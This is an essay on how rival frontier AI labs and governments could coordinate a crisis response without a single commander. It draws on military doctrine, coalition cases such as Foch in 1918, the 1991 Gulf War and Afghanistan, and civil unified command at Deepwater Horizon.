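# Unity of effort without unity of command among rival AI labs and governments

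## What a single commander provides and an AI crisis lacks

Unity of effort is coordinated action toward common objectives by participants who need not answer to the same commander. Under unity of command, by contrast, all the forces serving one purpose answer to a single responsible commander. Most armies prefer unity of command and fall back on unity of effort when the people they need, such as foreign troops, civilian agencies or relief organisations, take orders from somebody else.

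The companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier labs, have no common commander, and neither do the governments that regulate them or compete through them. Suppose one lab discovered that AI systems already in use were dangerous in a way the standard tests had missed. The response would depend on firms that compete for the same customers, regulators in several jurisdictions, and states that treat each other as adversaries. Could they agree on a goal beforehand and keep to it even when it put them at a disadvantage? Armies are a useful but slightly misleading comparison. They have long experience of getting people who are cut off from their superiors to work toward one end, but their solution depends on those superiors more than it first appears.

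### Acting on intent

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) states the traditional principle that responsibility for a campaign "is vested in a single responsible commander", who can reasonably expect to direct the forces allotted to the task. It also concedes that many of the capabilities a modern operation needs belong to other bodies with their own aims, and that the commander may have to work with them by "seeking to align multiple actors through a common unity of purpose". American doctrine calls this unity of effort, meaning cooperation toward common objectives among participants who need not belong to one command. Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020), which reports what the Pentagon's joint trainers have seen in working headquarters, advises commanders to use unity of command where it is feasible and to work toward unity of effort to reach capabilities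 they do not own.

Commander's intent lets people act when orders stop arriving. NATO defines it as "a clear, concise statement of what the force should do", together with the conditions that count as success. It has no fixed format, but it normally gives a purpose and one or more objectives. The purpose matters most when the plan fails. Suppose a battalion is ordered to take a bridge by dawn, but the enemy blows up the bridge first. If the battalion knows that the purpose was to let a relief column cross the river by noon, it can look for a ford instead.

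Joint Staff J7 defines mission command as "the conduct of military operations through decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders". Such orders give the task and the reason for it, and leave the method to the person carrying it out. Prussian officers developed the practice in the nineteenth century, after Napoleon beat their rigidly drilled army in 1806. American and British forces took it up in earnest in the 1980s.

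Civilians who borrow the idea of mission command tend to adopt the freedom it gives subordinates without the commander who grants that freedom and attaches substantial conditions to it. A senior officer quoted by Joint Staff J7 calls it a myth that mission command means little control. In his view, a commander's intent that everyone understands is a powerful means of control.

### What the superior does

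First, a superior writes the intent. Joint Staff J7 urges commanders to draft it themselves, because a planner's draft tends to pull the final text toward the staff's view of the problem. It also advises them to develop the intent with partners and subordinates, and to test it on a few readers before issuing it, because subordinates may read it very differently from how the commander meant it. Commanders should then revise it as the situation changes. This advice assumes an author with authority over the text, such as a general who can rewrite a sentence after learning that two brigades have read it differently.

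Disputes that remain after the drafting go to the same person or to someone higher up. In the arrangement that NATO calls supported and supporting commanders, one officer helps another of equal standing. A common superior sets up the relationship and arbitrates if the two cannot settle a disagreement by talking, often by changing who gets which assets. Disputes go to a higher authority even under "coordinating authority", one of the weaker forms of authority in the NATO text. An officer who holds it can require others to consult but cannot compel them to agree, and must refer the matter to the appropriate authority if they do not.

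The superior also moves resources. Joint Staff J7 lists munitions, airlift, intelligence support and cyber support among the things a higher authority may have to reassign quickly between commands. It observes that commanders do not need to own a capability if they are assured of getting it within the higher commander's priorities. With that assurance, a unit can give something up for the good of the whole and trust that someone is keeping track of what all the units need.

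A single commander can also deal with a subordinate who ignores the commander's intent. Under NATO's rules, a commander who delegates authority can always change the conditions, and can take the authority back during a mission. Contributing governments keep the power of formal discipline; according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), nations rarely if ever give up national command of their forces. An allied general can therefore take a job away from a foreign colonel, but only the colonel's own country can punish him, and the colonel knows who holds each power.

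An order also gives a subordinate permission to act. NATO requires commanders to pass down whatever authority a subordinate needs for the task, so an officer acting within the commander's intent seldom has to wonder whether an action is allowed. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, but are to exercise as little control as the mission allows and accept that subordinates will make mistakes. Joint Staff J7 wants decisions made in advance about who owns which risk and who may accept how much of it, often laid out in a chart of who approves what.

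The J7 paper is a collection of good practice, with anonymous generals in text boxes, and contains no measurements. Doctrine manuals describe how an army is meant to work, but they are good evidence of what the system assumes, and the American and NATO texts agree on that. In the *Joint Electronic Library*, the public collection of current American volumes (the foundational one, *Joint Warfighting*, dates from August 2023), the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe joint doctrine as official advice and put the commander's judgment above it in all situations. A commander therefore decides what to do when the doctrine doesn't fit the facts, but signing a common text doesn't give companies and states anyone to make that decision.

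Mission command relies on trust, which does not come with rank. NATO traces the trust between superiors, peers and subordinates to shared experience and a common culture, and an officer in the Joint Staff J7 paper warns that "You can't surge trust." Rivals could in principle build some trust without a commander by following J7's advice for dealing with outside partners, which is to find common interests, get to know people, exchange liaison officers and plan activities that help both sides. But J7's trainers also report that with civilian agencies and foreign forces there may be no clear authority to define the relationship, and that an agency that attends the meetings without objecting may not have agreed to anything.

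### Who would have to act

As of early December 2026, an AI crisis of any size would involve at least the bodies in the table below, which shows whom each can direct.

| Who would have to act | Whom they can direct | Where their authority stops |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI | Their own staff, models and computers | At the edge of the company |
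| US federal government | Companies on American soil, under existing law and any emergency powers that a president invokes | Short of a general, settled power to stop a training run or a release; no authority over labs in China |
| US states, California first among them | Developers that do business in the state, chiefly through duties to disclose and to report incidents | Well short of running a national response |
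| European Union | Companies that offer models on the EU market, which the European Commission can investigate, fine and require to restrict or recall a model | At most of what a lab trains and uses elsewhere |
| United Kingdom | Few labs directly: its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers | Short of a statutory power to halt a lab |
| China | Labs and public AI services in China, which need official clearance before launch | At the border |

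Nobody in the right-hand column has command over all the others. The US government comes closest, because most of the leading labs are American, and a president determined to stop them over a weekend might find a statute to try. But the labs are still asking for the government to have a general power to do this. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), published by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI and based on an Axios report, describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, an attempt by big firms to write rules that suit themselves. Whatever the motive, Amodei would be unlikely to propose such a power if officials already held it in usable form.

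The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not fill the gap either, because the commitments that six American companies signed in September are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies committed to having minimum standards for internal controls only by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Washington and Beijing have had a channel for talking about AI incidents since September, but it gives neither government any say over the other's labs.

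Unlike an army, the group does not even have a settled membership. The chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft, whose leaders joined the call for limits that Axios reported, did not. No Chinese lab signed either.

Events in autumn 2026 suggest that rival AI labs can quickly agree on a general aim without a leader, but not necessarily on how to pursue it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest labs, after years of feuding, endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes two different approaches to restraint on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman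 and Greg Brockman published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Nobody was in a position to choose between the two approaches.

Anthropic's delay applied only to Anthropic, and even there smaller research runs continued. Amodei concluded that "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". He had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a company that slows down alone gains if the law makes its rivals slow down too, and Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks. But that interest is also evidence of what the labs lack. A lab that pauses alone can lose customers to its rivals, a risk that a battalion commander who halts on orders doesn't face from the next battalion.

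### The test-failure case

In a hypothetical case, Lab A finds on a Friday that a safety test used by every frontier lab misses dangerous behaviour in its newest class of model. Four rival labs, two governments that regulate them and one rival state with labs of its own have 72 hours to respond. That is enough time for many phone calls but too little to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, so the parties must rely on the agreements, powers and habits they already have.

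If all of them had one commander, Lab A's engineers would report the failure to that person. The commander would tell all five labs to stop relying on the test, tell Labs B and C to try to reproduce the failure on their own models, and move computing capacity from Lab D to the team writing a replacement test. If Lab E objected that the order didn't cover a model already on sale, the commander would say that it did, and would replace Lab E's management if the sales continued. If the alarm proved false, the commander would be accountable for the lost weekend.

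Without the commander, Lab A has to decide whether to believe its own result, which might be an artefact of how it ran the test. It then has to decide whom to tell and how much. An explanation full enough for others to check could reveal how A trains its models, and would show anyone with bad intentions what the test fails to catch. A must also decide whether to withdraw its own model without knowing whether others will withdraw theirs.

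Labs B to E receive a warning from a competitor, and acting on it may mean pulling a product. Each has to judge whether the warning is genuine, whether its own models share the problem, and whether to suspend sales, training or internal use while it finds out. Each would much rather know what the other three are doing before it decides. On Saturday, a lawyer at one of them will ask whether five competitors can legally agree to stop selling.

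The two governments have a different set of decisions. Suppose one hosts the labs and the other mainly has their customers. Officials in both must work out whether a failed test that has not yet hurt anyone triggers any of their legal powers. They must then decide whether to order, ask or wait, whether to share what they know with each other, and whether to warn the public before anyone has a remedy. The government that hosts the labs can stop more of their work, but it also has more to lose by doing so.

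If someone tells the rival state the story, its officials have to decide whether to believe it, and an adversary's urgent suggestion that everyone pause looks a lot like a trick. If they do believe it, they can check their own labs, which may use the same test, or spend the weekend catching up, or both. If nobody tells them, they may still notice something odd in the other side's data centres and have to guess what it means.

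The weekend can go badly without any of these people being reckless. Lab A can wait for confirmation, Lab B for Lab A's data, the first government for a legal trigger, and the second government for the first to act. Each delay is easy to defend, but together they use up the 72 hours.

### The argument for shared intent

The proposed substitute for a commander in an AI crisis is shared intent, meaning a purpose, an end state and limits agreed between parties who have no common superior. NATO doctrine already expects that a commander who works with outside bodies may have to negotiate the intent with them, rather than direct them as he would his own troops.

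1. The parties agree beforehand on a purpose, an end state and limits, in terms definite enough to rule some actions out.
2. They recognise the trigger together. A trigger is an observable event that they agreed beforehand would call for action, and each party must know that it has happened and know that the others know.
3. Each party has a reason to comply that survives the cost of complying.
4. Each party has permission to comply, from the law, from its owners and from its government.
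5. Parties that share no goal can at least keep from colliding with one another.

If all five hold, shared intent can do most of what a commander would have done.

The first four premises concern parties that want broadly the same outcome, such as the five labs and the two governments that regulate them. Each replaces something a common superior would supply: the written intent, the common picture of events, the rewards and penalties, and the delegated authority. The fifth concerns the rival state. It has no counterpart inside an army, where a common superior keeps units from interfering with each other, but armies face the same problem with organisations outside their command structure. NATO warns that coordination and deconfliction (keeping out of each other's way) may be the best a commander can get from those organisations.

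Even if every premise of the argument is true, shared intent provides most of what a single commander does, but not all of it. No party to a shared intent can take computing capacity from Lab D and give it to Lab A, unless D promised it beforehand and keeps the promise. No one is accountable for the whole response either. If the alarm proves false, five boards and two sets of ministers will each answer for their own part of the weekend, and some of them will be more reluctant to act the next time Lab A calls.

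The premises also depend on one another. A lab that doubts whether its rivals have permission to stop selling has less reason to stop. If the purpose is so vague that everyone could sign it, nobody can tell whether the trigger has occurred. But people who are frightened enough may improvise a purpose, and a law that put one body in charge would make the third premise much less demanding, though for the parties under that law this would amount to bringing back the commander.

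The argument fails if any of its premises fails outright, and any one can fail while the others hold, so each has to be tested separately. All five labs may want the same thing and still not know, on Saturday morning, that the other four have seen Lab A's data. They may know this, but each may wait for another to withdraw its product first. They may all be willing to withdraw, but their lawyers may tell them that five competitors who agree to stop selling have formed a cartel. Or the labs and both governments may get everything right, but the rival state may mistake the sudden drop in activity at five companies' data centres for the start of something worse.

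## Unity of effort among allied armies

Allied armies share an enemy and often a headquarters, but they have no common superior, and each answers to a government that can say no. Five labs and three governments with 72 hours to act are therefore more like a coalition than like a general and his battalions. Some coalitions have held together well without anyone in full command.

### What a government lends and what it keeps

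Soldiers in a coalition have two chains of command, one to the coalition's headquarters and one to their own country. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three ways of organising the coalition's chain. In an integrated structure, such as NATO's, a single commander works with a staff from all the member countries, and nationalities are mixed as far down the chain as the mission needs. In a lead-nation structure, the partners put their forces under one country, which supplies the commander, most of the staff and usually the working language, while each unit below is drawn from a single country. The American-led force in Iraq after 2003 worked this way. In a parallel structure, no one commands the whole force. Each country or group of countries keeps its own headquarters, and officers from all of them meet in a coordination centre.

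The Joint Chiefs advise commanders to avoid the parallel structure if they can, because they expect unity of effort to grow with centralisation. Rival labs don't have that choice, since five companies with no common superior can form a parallel structure at best.

Under the other two structures, governments lend a coalition commander authority on negotiated, written terms. A commander with operational control can give a foreign unit missions, choose its objectives and combine it with other units. Tactical control is narrower and covers only the detailed, usually local, direction of movements for a task already set. In the 2007 edition of their manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff left operational control and administration with the unit's parent commander while a foreign officer held tactical control. A French general with tactical control of an American battalion could tell it which road to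 take to a bridge, but could not send it to a different bridge the next week.

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-16* (2024), a manual on working with foreign forces, notes that NATO and the United States define the same command terms differently. NATO's version of operational control, for instance, does not let the holder split a unit and use the parts separately. After more than seventy years of alliance, the Army still prints a table showing who may do what under each term.

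A government that places its troops under a foreign commander keeps the power to discipline them, appoint their officers and withdraw them. An American president, for example, can put troops under a foreign general's operational control but can end their part in the operation at any time. The U.S. Army reports that governments may also disagree about when the foreign commander's control should begin, which leaves the coalition commander less time to train the troops.

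### Caveats and the red card

A caveat is a restriction that a government places on what its forces may do under coalition command. Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats* gives typical examples, such as bans on operating in a certain place, firing unless fired upon, or taking part in a certain kind of operation. In NATO operations, each contingent names an officer who holds the national "red card" and can tell the coalition that the country cannot or will not carry out a task. The officer sometimes decides alone but quite often has to phone the capital first. In coalition air campaigns, national teams check each target before their own country's aircraft may strike it.

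NATO's members agree in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each commits only to take "such action as it deems necessary". A government can therefore keep this promise by sending only a field hospital to the war.

Contingents normally give notice of their official restrictions but are less open about unofficial ones, which a commander may discover only when he asks for something. Officers also speak of soft caveats, where a unit holds back on its own initiative because it expects trouble at home. More than one senior commander told Saideman and Auerswald that unstated caveats were "insidious". A general who knows in advance that a contingent will not attack can have it guard a road and send another unit instead, but one who finds out on the morning of the attack has a gap in his line.

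### Foch, 1918

On 21 March 1918 the German army broke through the British line in northern France, close to where it joined the French. Douglas Haig commanded the British armies there and Philippe Pétain the French. They had no common superior, only an agreement between themselves to lend each other divisions, and Haig had recently refused to contribute to a common reserve that the Allied governments wanted. The agreement broke down within a week. Pétain was prepared to fall back to cover Paris, and Haig would then have had to cover the Channel ports. Both men were doing what their own governments expected, but a gap would have opened near Amiens, and the Germans could have fought each army separately.

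On 26 March 1918, at Doullens, French and British ministers charged the French general Ferdinand Foch with coordinating the Allied armies on the Western Front. The first draft of the agreement covered only the area around Amiens, and by Haig's account, he asked for it to cover the whole front. Coordination soon proved too weak, since Foch could persuade but not direct. On 3 April, at Beauvais, the French and British governments, now joined by the American government, gave him "the strategic direction of military operations". The national commanders kept tactical control of their armies, and each could appeal to his government if he thought an order from Foch endangered his army.

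The governments set the aim, which in the first days was to keep the British and French armies joined in front of Amiens, and any of the three national commanders could refuse by appealing. The Germans did not take Amiens, but Foch deserves only part of the credit, because French divisions were already on their way when he took over and the attackers had outrun their supplies.

The following months are better evidence of how the arrangement worked, because the commanders mostly bargained with each other, knowing that an appeal was possible. In July Foch wanted British divisions for Champagne, while Haig expected an attack in Flanders. London let Haig know that it would back him if he objected, but he sent the divisions anyway. In August Foch pressed him to keep attacking east of Amiens, where German resistance had stiffened. Haig replied that he answered to his own government for British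 troops, and Foch let him attack farther north instead. At the end of August the American commander, John Pershing, refused to let Foch divide the American army, and they agreed on a new plan that kept it whole.

Pétain was the exception. In June the French government took away his right of appeal, which it could do because he and Foch were both French generals under its authority.

### The Gulf, 1991

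After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Arab and Western governments sent armies to Saudi Arabia that could not easily serve under one general. The Joint Chiefs describe the solution as a mixture of the lead-nation and parallel structures. The United States led the non-Arab forces, and Saudi Arabia led the Arab and Islamic forces, including an Egyptian corps, a Syrian division and troops from the Gulf states, Morocco and Senegal. A coordination centre staffed by both sides could pass on information and sort out problems but could not give orders to either.

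The UN Security Council had set the aim in November 1990, when it authorised states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The aim was narrow enough for both Syria and the United States to accept. Every government could refuse a task, and the Arab governments were willing to fight for Kuwait but not to invade Iraq. The planners therefore gave the Arab armies sectors facing Kuwait, while American, British and French forces made the long sweep through Iraqi territory. Because the plan already accounted for the Arab governments' objection, nobody had to raise it again during the fighting.

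The French division shows how a government could lend authority over its troops for a single job. France kept the division under its own command during the months of defence. On 17 January 1991, the day the air campaign began, France gave operational control to Gary Luck, the American general who led the XVIII Airborne Corps. Luck told the division to take As Salman, a town 90 miles inside Iraq with a long runway and a supply road. He then put about 4,200 Americans under its commander, Bernard Janvier, including an infantry brigade, five artillery battalions and military police to handle prisoners. The division crossed the border on 24 February and took the town two days later. Almost all the Americans returned to American command soon afterwards. Each general had commanded the other country's soldiers, which probably helped them cooperate.

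The ground war lasted about a hundred hours and Iraq left Kuwait. It was not a demanding test of the command arrangements, because the coalition was so much stronger than the Iraqi army that a clumsier structure would probably have won too. The narrow aim also had a drawback, since the partners had agreed on nothing beyond freeing Kuwait.

### Pristina airfield, 1999

In June 1999, after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a NATO-led force prepared to enter Kosovo as Serbian troops left. The UN Security Council and the NATO governments had given the force the aim of securing the province, but they had not settled the role of Russia, which wanted its own zone. On 12 June about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airfield at Pristina before NATO's troops got there.

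General Wesley Clark, NATO's American commander in Europe, feared that Moscow would fly in reinforcements and split Kosovo. He ordered the British general Mike Jackson, who commanded NATO's force there, to block the runway. Jackson refused and, by his own account, told Clark that he was not going to start the Third World War for him. Both men then called their own capitals. Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, backed Jackson, while Clark found little support in Washington for forcing the matter.

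Clark outranked Jackson in NATO's chain of command. In a purely national force, Jackson would have had to obey or lose his job, but in NATO he could refer the order to the British government, which could refuse it.

The crisis then faded. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria kept Russian transport aircraft out of their airspace, so the reinforcements could not arrive. British soldiers shared food and water with the Russians, who had run short of both. On 18 June Washington and Moscow agreed on how Russian troops would serve in the force. Clark's defenders can say that he was right about the danger and that closing the airspace removed it, while Jackson's can say that this was a safer way to get the same result. Both generals defended their conduct in memoirs, but neither could know what the Russians on the runway would have done.

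Jackson told Clark directly that he would not carry out the order, and explained why. Each general could also reach a national superior within hours, and those superiors knew each other and could talk. The refusal left the coalition intact, although it weakened Clark's authority.

### Afghanistan

Foreign troops in Afghanistan served for years under two commands. The United States led Operation Enduring Freedom, which hunted al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) began with a UN mandate to protect the area around Kabul. NATO later took it over and expanded it across the country in 2005 and 2006. Maloney (2007) objected that this arrangement at the very least violated unity of command, and noted that the United States contributed troops to both forces. By 2010 one American general held both commands.

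NATO's members set the aims of ISAF, its force in Afghanistan, by consensus. *NATO at War* (2014) explains that a reluctant member could stay out, choose what to contribute, or attach caveats, which restricted how its troops could be used. Many attached caveats, and Saideman and Auerswald report between 50 and 80 known ones. That range comes from two senior officers at NATO's military headquarters, and nobody counted the unwritten caveats. Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 officials and officers and rated the 16 countries that had at least 500 soldiers in Afghanistan in December 2009.

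| Who decides on the use of troops | Tight caveats | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition cabinet | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark |
| President, or a government of one party | Romania, Spain | Australia | Poland, United Kingdom, United States; Canada and France from a medium start |

(Turkey had a coalition cabinet only until 2002, and Australia until 2007.)

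They argue that when several parties must agree before troops can go, the least enthusiastic party asks for conditions and must consent again to every later change. A president or single-party prime minister can decide alone, so much depends on what that person has learned from earlier wars. Public opinion explains less than one might expect. Only about 21 percent of Poles supported the mission, yet Polish troops had few restrictions, while about 38 percent of Germans supported it and German troops had many. Sixteen countries is a small sample for building a theory, and the two scholars made the ratings themselves because most governments keep their rules secret. Almost anything a leader does can also be made to fit an explanation based on individual leaders' experience.

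The restrictions mattered most when troops had to move. Germany kept its troops largely in the north, and when an Afghan battalion with a German training team of 30 to 40 soldiers left to fight in the south, the team stayed behind. Several Canadian officers said that after a mass prison break in 2008, a French team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late because they were waiting for permission from Paris.

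Canada's record had been no better. In 2002 its ground commander had to phone home almost every time his troops were to leave their base. Two years later Ottawa sometimes took a day or more to answer. The Canadian general Rick Hillier, who took to calling his country's battalion, CANBAT, the "CAN'T BAT", had to call Ottawa to overrule a Canadian colonel even when he commanded all of ISAF.

In 2005 Hillier became head of the Canadian armed forces and changed the rule so that commanders notified headquarters of operations instead of seeking its approval. One later commander received a letter of instruction that gave him "full freedom to authorize and conduct operations as you see fit" and asked him to tell headquarters beforehand where he could. It took only one officer who had suffered under the old rule to change it, even though Canada had a minority government at the time, its troops were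 moving into one of the most dangerous provinces, and the coalition's structure had stayed the same.

General John Craddock, then NATO's top commander, said that caveats increased the risk to every soldier in Afghanistan. Saideman and Auerswald blame caveats and troop shortages for giving insurgents room to recover, so that the United States had to nearly double its force in 2009. *NATO at War* adds missing equipment to these causes. Kingsley (2014), a doctoral thesis on ISAF from 2002 to 2012, connects caveats with repeated security crises. None of these claims isolates the effect of caveats, and the officers who complained most came from countries that had few caveats. The likely alternative to troops with caveats was no troops at all. Saideman and Auerswald accept that a cabinet that cannot agree on conditions either sends nobody or falls. In 2009 Germany had 4,280 soldiers in Afghanistan,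 more than any country except the United States and Britain, and the north would have had fewer troops without them.

### What stood in for a commander

Narrow aims accounted for much of the allies' unity. "Keep the armies joined" and "get Iraq out of Kuwait" made clear what counted as success, and partners who disagreed about nearly everything else could accept them. In Kosovo, the agreement left out Russia's role, and the quarrel was over that role. In Afghanistan, the aim grew, and governments that had signed up for something like peacekeeping around Kabul ended up fighting a war across the whole country under restrictions suited to peacekeeping.

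Allied armies use liaison officers to coordinate where one army cannot simply give another orders. From April 1918 Haig kept a senior general at Foch's headquarters. The Joint Chiefs find that American forces usually need more liaison staff than they planned for, and warn against letting liaison officers make decisions in their commanders' place. The U.S. Army wants units to send their best people. Liaison officers may answer routine questions for their own command, but the host headquarters cannot give orders through them. In Afghanistan, one American liaison team had to pass information between several classified networks that did not connect, and a shared coalition network arrived late because governments were reluctant to share information, even though they were treaty allies.

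Allies with separate areas of responsibility had less to agree on. In 1991 the Americans and Saudis had to agree on the boundary between their forces and the timing of the attack, but not on each other's methods. This works as long as problems don't cross the boundary. In 2009 American reinforcements pushed Afghan insurgents out of the south and into the German sector, where attacks rose sharply. That April the German defence minister lifted some of the limits on offensive operations and heavy weapons, and parliament's defence committee found out in July.

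Refusals did less damage when everyone knew about them in advance. The Arab governments' refusal to enter Iraq did the 1991 coalition almost no harm because the plan already allowed for it. Foch could work with the right of appeal because the stated ground was danger to the army and everyone knew who would hear the appeal. In Afghanistan, commanders most resented the unwritten restrictions.

### How far labs resemble allies

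The obvious objection to comparing AI labs with allied armies is that allies are on the same side. They face a common enemy, and the NATO members among them have a treaty, decades of joint exercises, and the same map symbols and format for orders. Labs compete for customers, staff and money, and in the test-failure case the danger comes from the products they sell.

The objection is partly right, but it overstates what coalitions need. Syrian troops joined the 1991 coalition against Iraq although Washington listed Syria as a state sponsor of terrorism and had no treaty of alliance with it. From 2009 a multinational task force, NATO ships and an EU force patrolled against pirates off Somalia, and they coordinated with the Chinese, Russian and Indian navies. The Joint Chiefs credit the patrols with defeating the pirates. The armed guards that shipowners hired also deserve some credit, but the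 navies did cooperate, and nobody commanded all their ships. So rivals can achieve unity of effort without friendship or a treaty, provided that the same outsider is hurting all of them and that they can divide up the job.

Unlike allied armies, rival labs have no common enemy. A country that held back in Afghanistan saved lives and money, but it took nothing from Canada. If four labs withdraw a model and Lab E does not, Lab E gains their customers. A limit that would look like caution in an army can therefore be a business strategy in a lab, and the other four labs cannot easily tell which it is. The right of appeal also depended on having a common enemy. The Allied governments could trust Haig with that right because the British government wanted Foch to succeed, whereas Lab E's board may not much mind if Lab A fails.

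Some of the military methods do not carry over to AI labs. Luck and Janvier could lend each other brigades because the troops would come home afterwards and both governments wanted to take As Salman. No lab would put its engineers under a rival's operational control, and a "lead lab" that directed the others would have authority over its own competitors. Liaison could work only in a more limited form. Allied armies had trouble sharing secrets even with officers who had no commercial use for them. An engineer from Lab A could sit with Lab B's team and explain the failed test, but B would know that she was also seeing how it works.

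Separate areas suit labs rather well, because each lab can test and withdraw its own models without taking a rival's orders. The weakness is the one that appeared in northern Afghanistan. If four labs withdraw their products, users will move to the fifth lab's product and be exposed to any problem that lab's test missed.

Declared refusals carry over best, because they require no trust. Before any crisis, each lab can state what it will not do, such as hand over training data or cut off hospitals without notice, and the others can plan around it. Each lab can also name the person who holds its red card and let that person say yes or no without a board meeting. A delay of a day or more, like Ottawa's, would use up at least a third of the 72 hours. The finding about coalition cabinets comes from 16 democracies, and applying it to companies is a big leap. If it does apply, labs where several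 bodies must approve a withdrawal will declare more limits and take longer to drop them. Soft caveats are also a risk. Lab D's engineers may hold back over the weekend because they assume the lawyers would object, though nobody has asked.

The declarations have to exist before the crisis, and the allied record on this is discouraging. In February 1917 the British and French governments put Haig under a French general, Robert Nivelle, but only for one offensive. They fought the same enemy in the same country for more than three and a half years before they appointed anyone to coordinate their armies beyond a single offensive. After the German attack began, they took five days to agree on Foch's first, inadequate mandate and thirteen to agree on one he could use.

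## Companies and regulators working to one set of objectives

In 1918, the Allied governments took thirteen days, during a battle they were losing, to find someone who could settle disputes between their generals. The agencies of a single government have such a person from the start. If the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagree about how to clean up an oil spill, both answer to the American president, and neither can withdraw in protest as a foreign contingent can.

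But the president is a distant superior. Congress gives each agency its own law and budget, and a president who wants two agencies to work together cannot simply give one the other's legal powers. Soldiers from different services also share a doctrine, as McArthur, Marshall and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interorganizational Cooperation III of III*, while civilian agencies work from their own mandates and rules, which offices within an agency may interpret differently. Vocabulary also causes trouble. Military officers like to "coordinate", which civilian officials can hear as a claim to be in charge. Diplomats prefer to "collaborate", and relief organisations, which need every side to think them impartial, may go no further than "cooperate".

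Separate mandates can also keep officials from putting together what they know. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was trading heavily with borrowed money, and it dealt with banks, securities firms and futures exchanges, which had different regulators. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reconstructs what each regulator knew. The Federal Reserve surveyed large banks' dealings with hedge funds that winter and concluded that the banks had the risk under control. In March the futures regulator received a report from LTCM that showed its borrowing and its enormous positions, and saw nothing to question. In August the securities regulator heard that the fund was in trouble, but the brokers it asked held their exposure in affiliates that it had no power to examine. None of the three thought its information important enough to pass on.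 GAO doubted that sharing would have been enough, because regulators were counting only the exposure left after collateral, which looked small.

### Who sits in a unified command

American emergency services have a standard method for such situations. California fire services devised the Incident Command System after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different departments arrived with different radios and different ideas of who was in charge. An ordinary fire has one incident commander. If no single agency has the authority or the resources to handle an incident, the agencies form a unified command. According to *Unified Command*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, this structure has no single commander and works through objectives that its members approve jointly.

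Suppose a tanker of chlorine overturns on a bridge between two counties.

1. Each body with legal responsibility for part of the incident sends one person who can commit it. Here that means two fire chiefs, a state police commander and an official from the state environmental agency.
2. They meet at one command post and tell each other what they must achieve, what they can supply and what the law forbids them to do.
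3. They agree on one list of objectives for the next working period, usually 12 or 24 hours. It might be to clear the bridge, stop the leak and keep people downwind indoors.
4. They choose one operations chief to direct all the crews, and a joint staff writes one plan.
5. When the period ends, they look at the results and write the next list.

The plan is called an incident action plan, and the National Fire Academy's *Introduction to Unified Command for All-Hazard Incidents* trains students to direct a response from it. Each responder reports to only one supervisor, which FEMA calls unity of command, although the chiefs at the top remain equals. A firefighter from the east county may take orders from a west-county captain for the day, but her own department still employs and can discipline her. The police can still arrest the driver, and the environmental agency can still fine the haulage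 company.

If the chiefs cannot agree, they usually defer to the agency with the main legal responsibility for the disputed point, or refer the dispute to their own superiors. Such deadlocks are less likely than they sound because objectives last only until the next morning, when a chief who dislikes one can argue against it again with new evidence.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven people died. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the broken pipe about 5,000 feet below the surface. The Coast Guard set up a regional unified command on 23 April. The command came to include the federal government, four states and BP, according to *Unified Command*, from the drilling contractors' association IADC.

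BP was part of the command because federal rules include the company that spilled the oil, the "responsible party". That company usually knows its own equipment best, and because it pays in the end, the government would rather have it pay for the work directly than recover the money in court. When members of the command disagree, the rules give the decision to a Coast Guard officer called the federal on-scene coordinator, according to *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. In a spill that seriously threatens public health, that officer must direct the whole response.

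*Stopping the Spill*, a companion draft by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, covers the work at the wellhead. BP's engineers wrote a detailed procedure for each operation. In Houston, officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, checked the procedure for hazards and approved it. They sent it to the command in Louisiana, where a senior MMS official reviewed it again, and the coordinator gave final permission.

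Approving the plans gave officials less control than it appeared to, because they could not have written the plans themselves. MMS had at most four or five staff in Houston trying to oversee BP's efforts. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. Officials in Washington asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, and both said they would hire one of the big oil companies.

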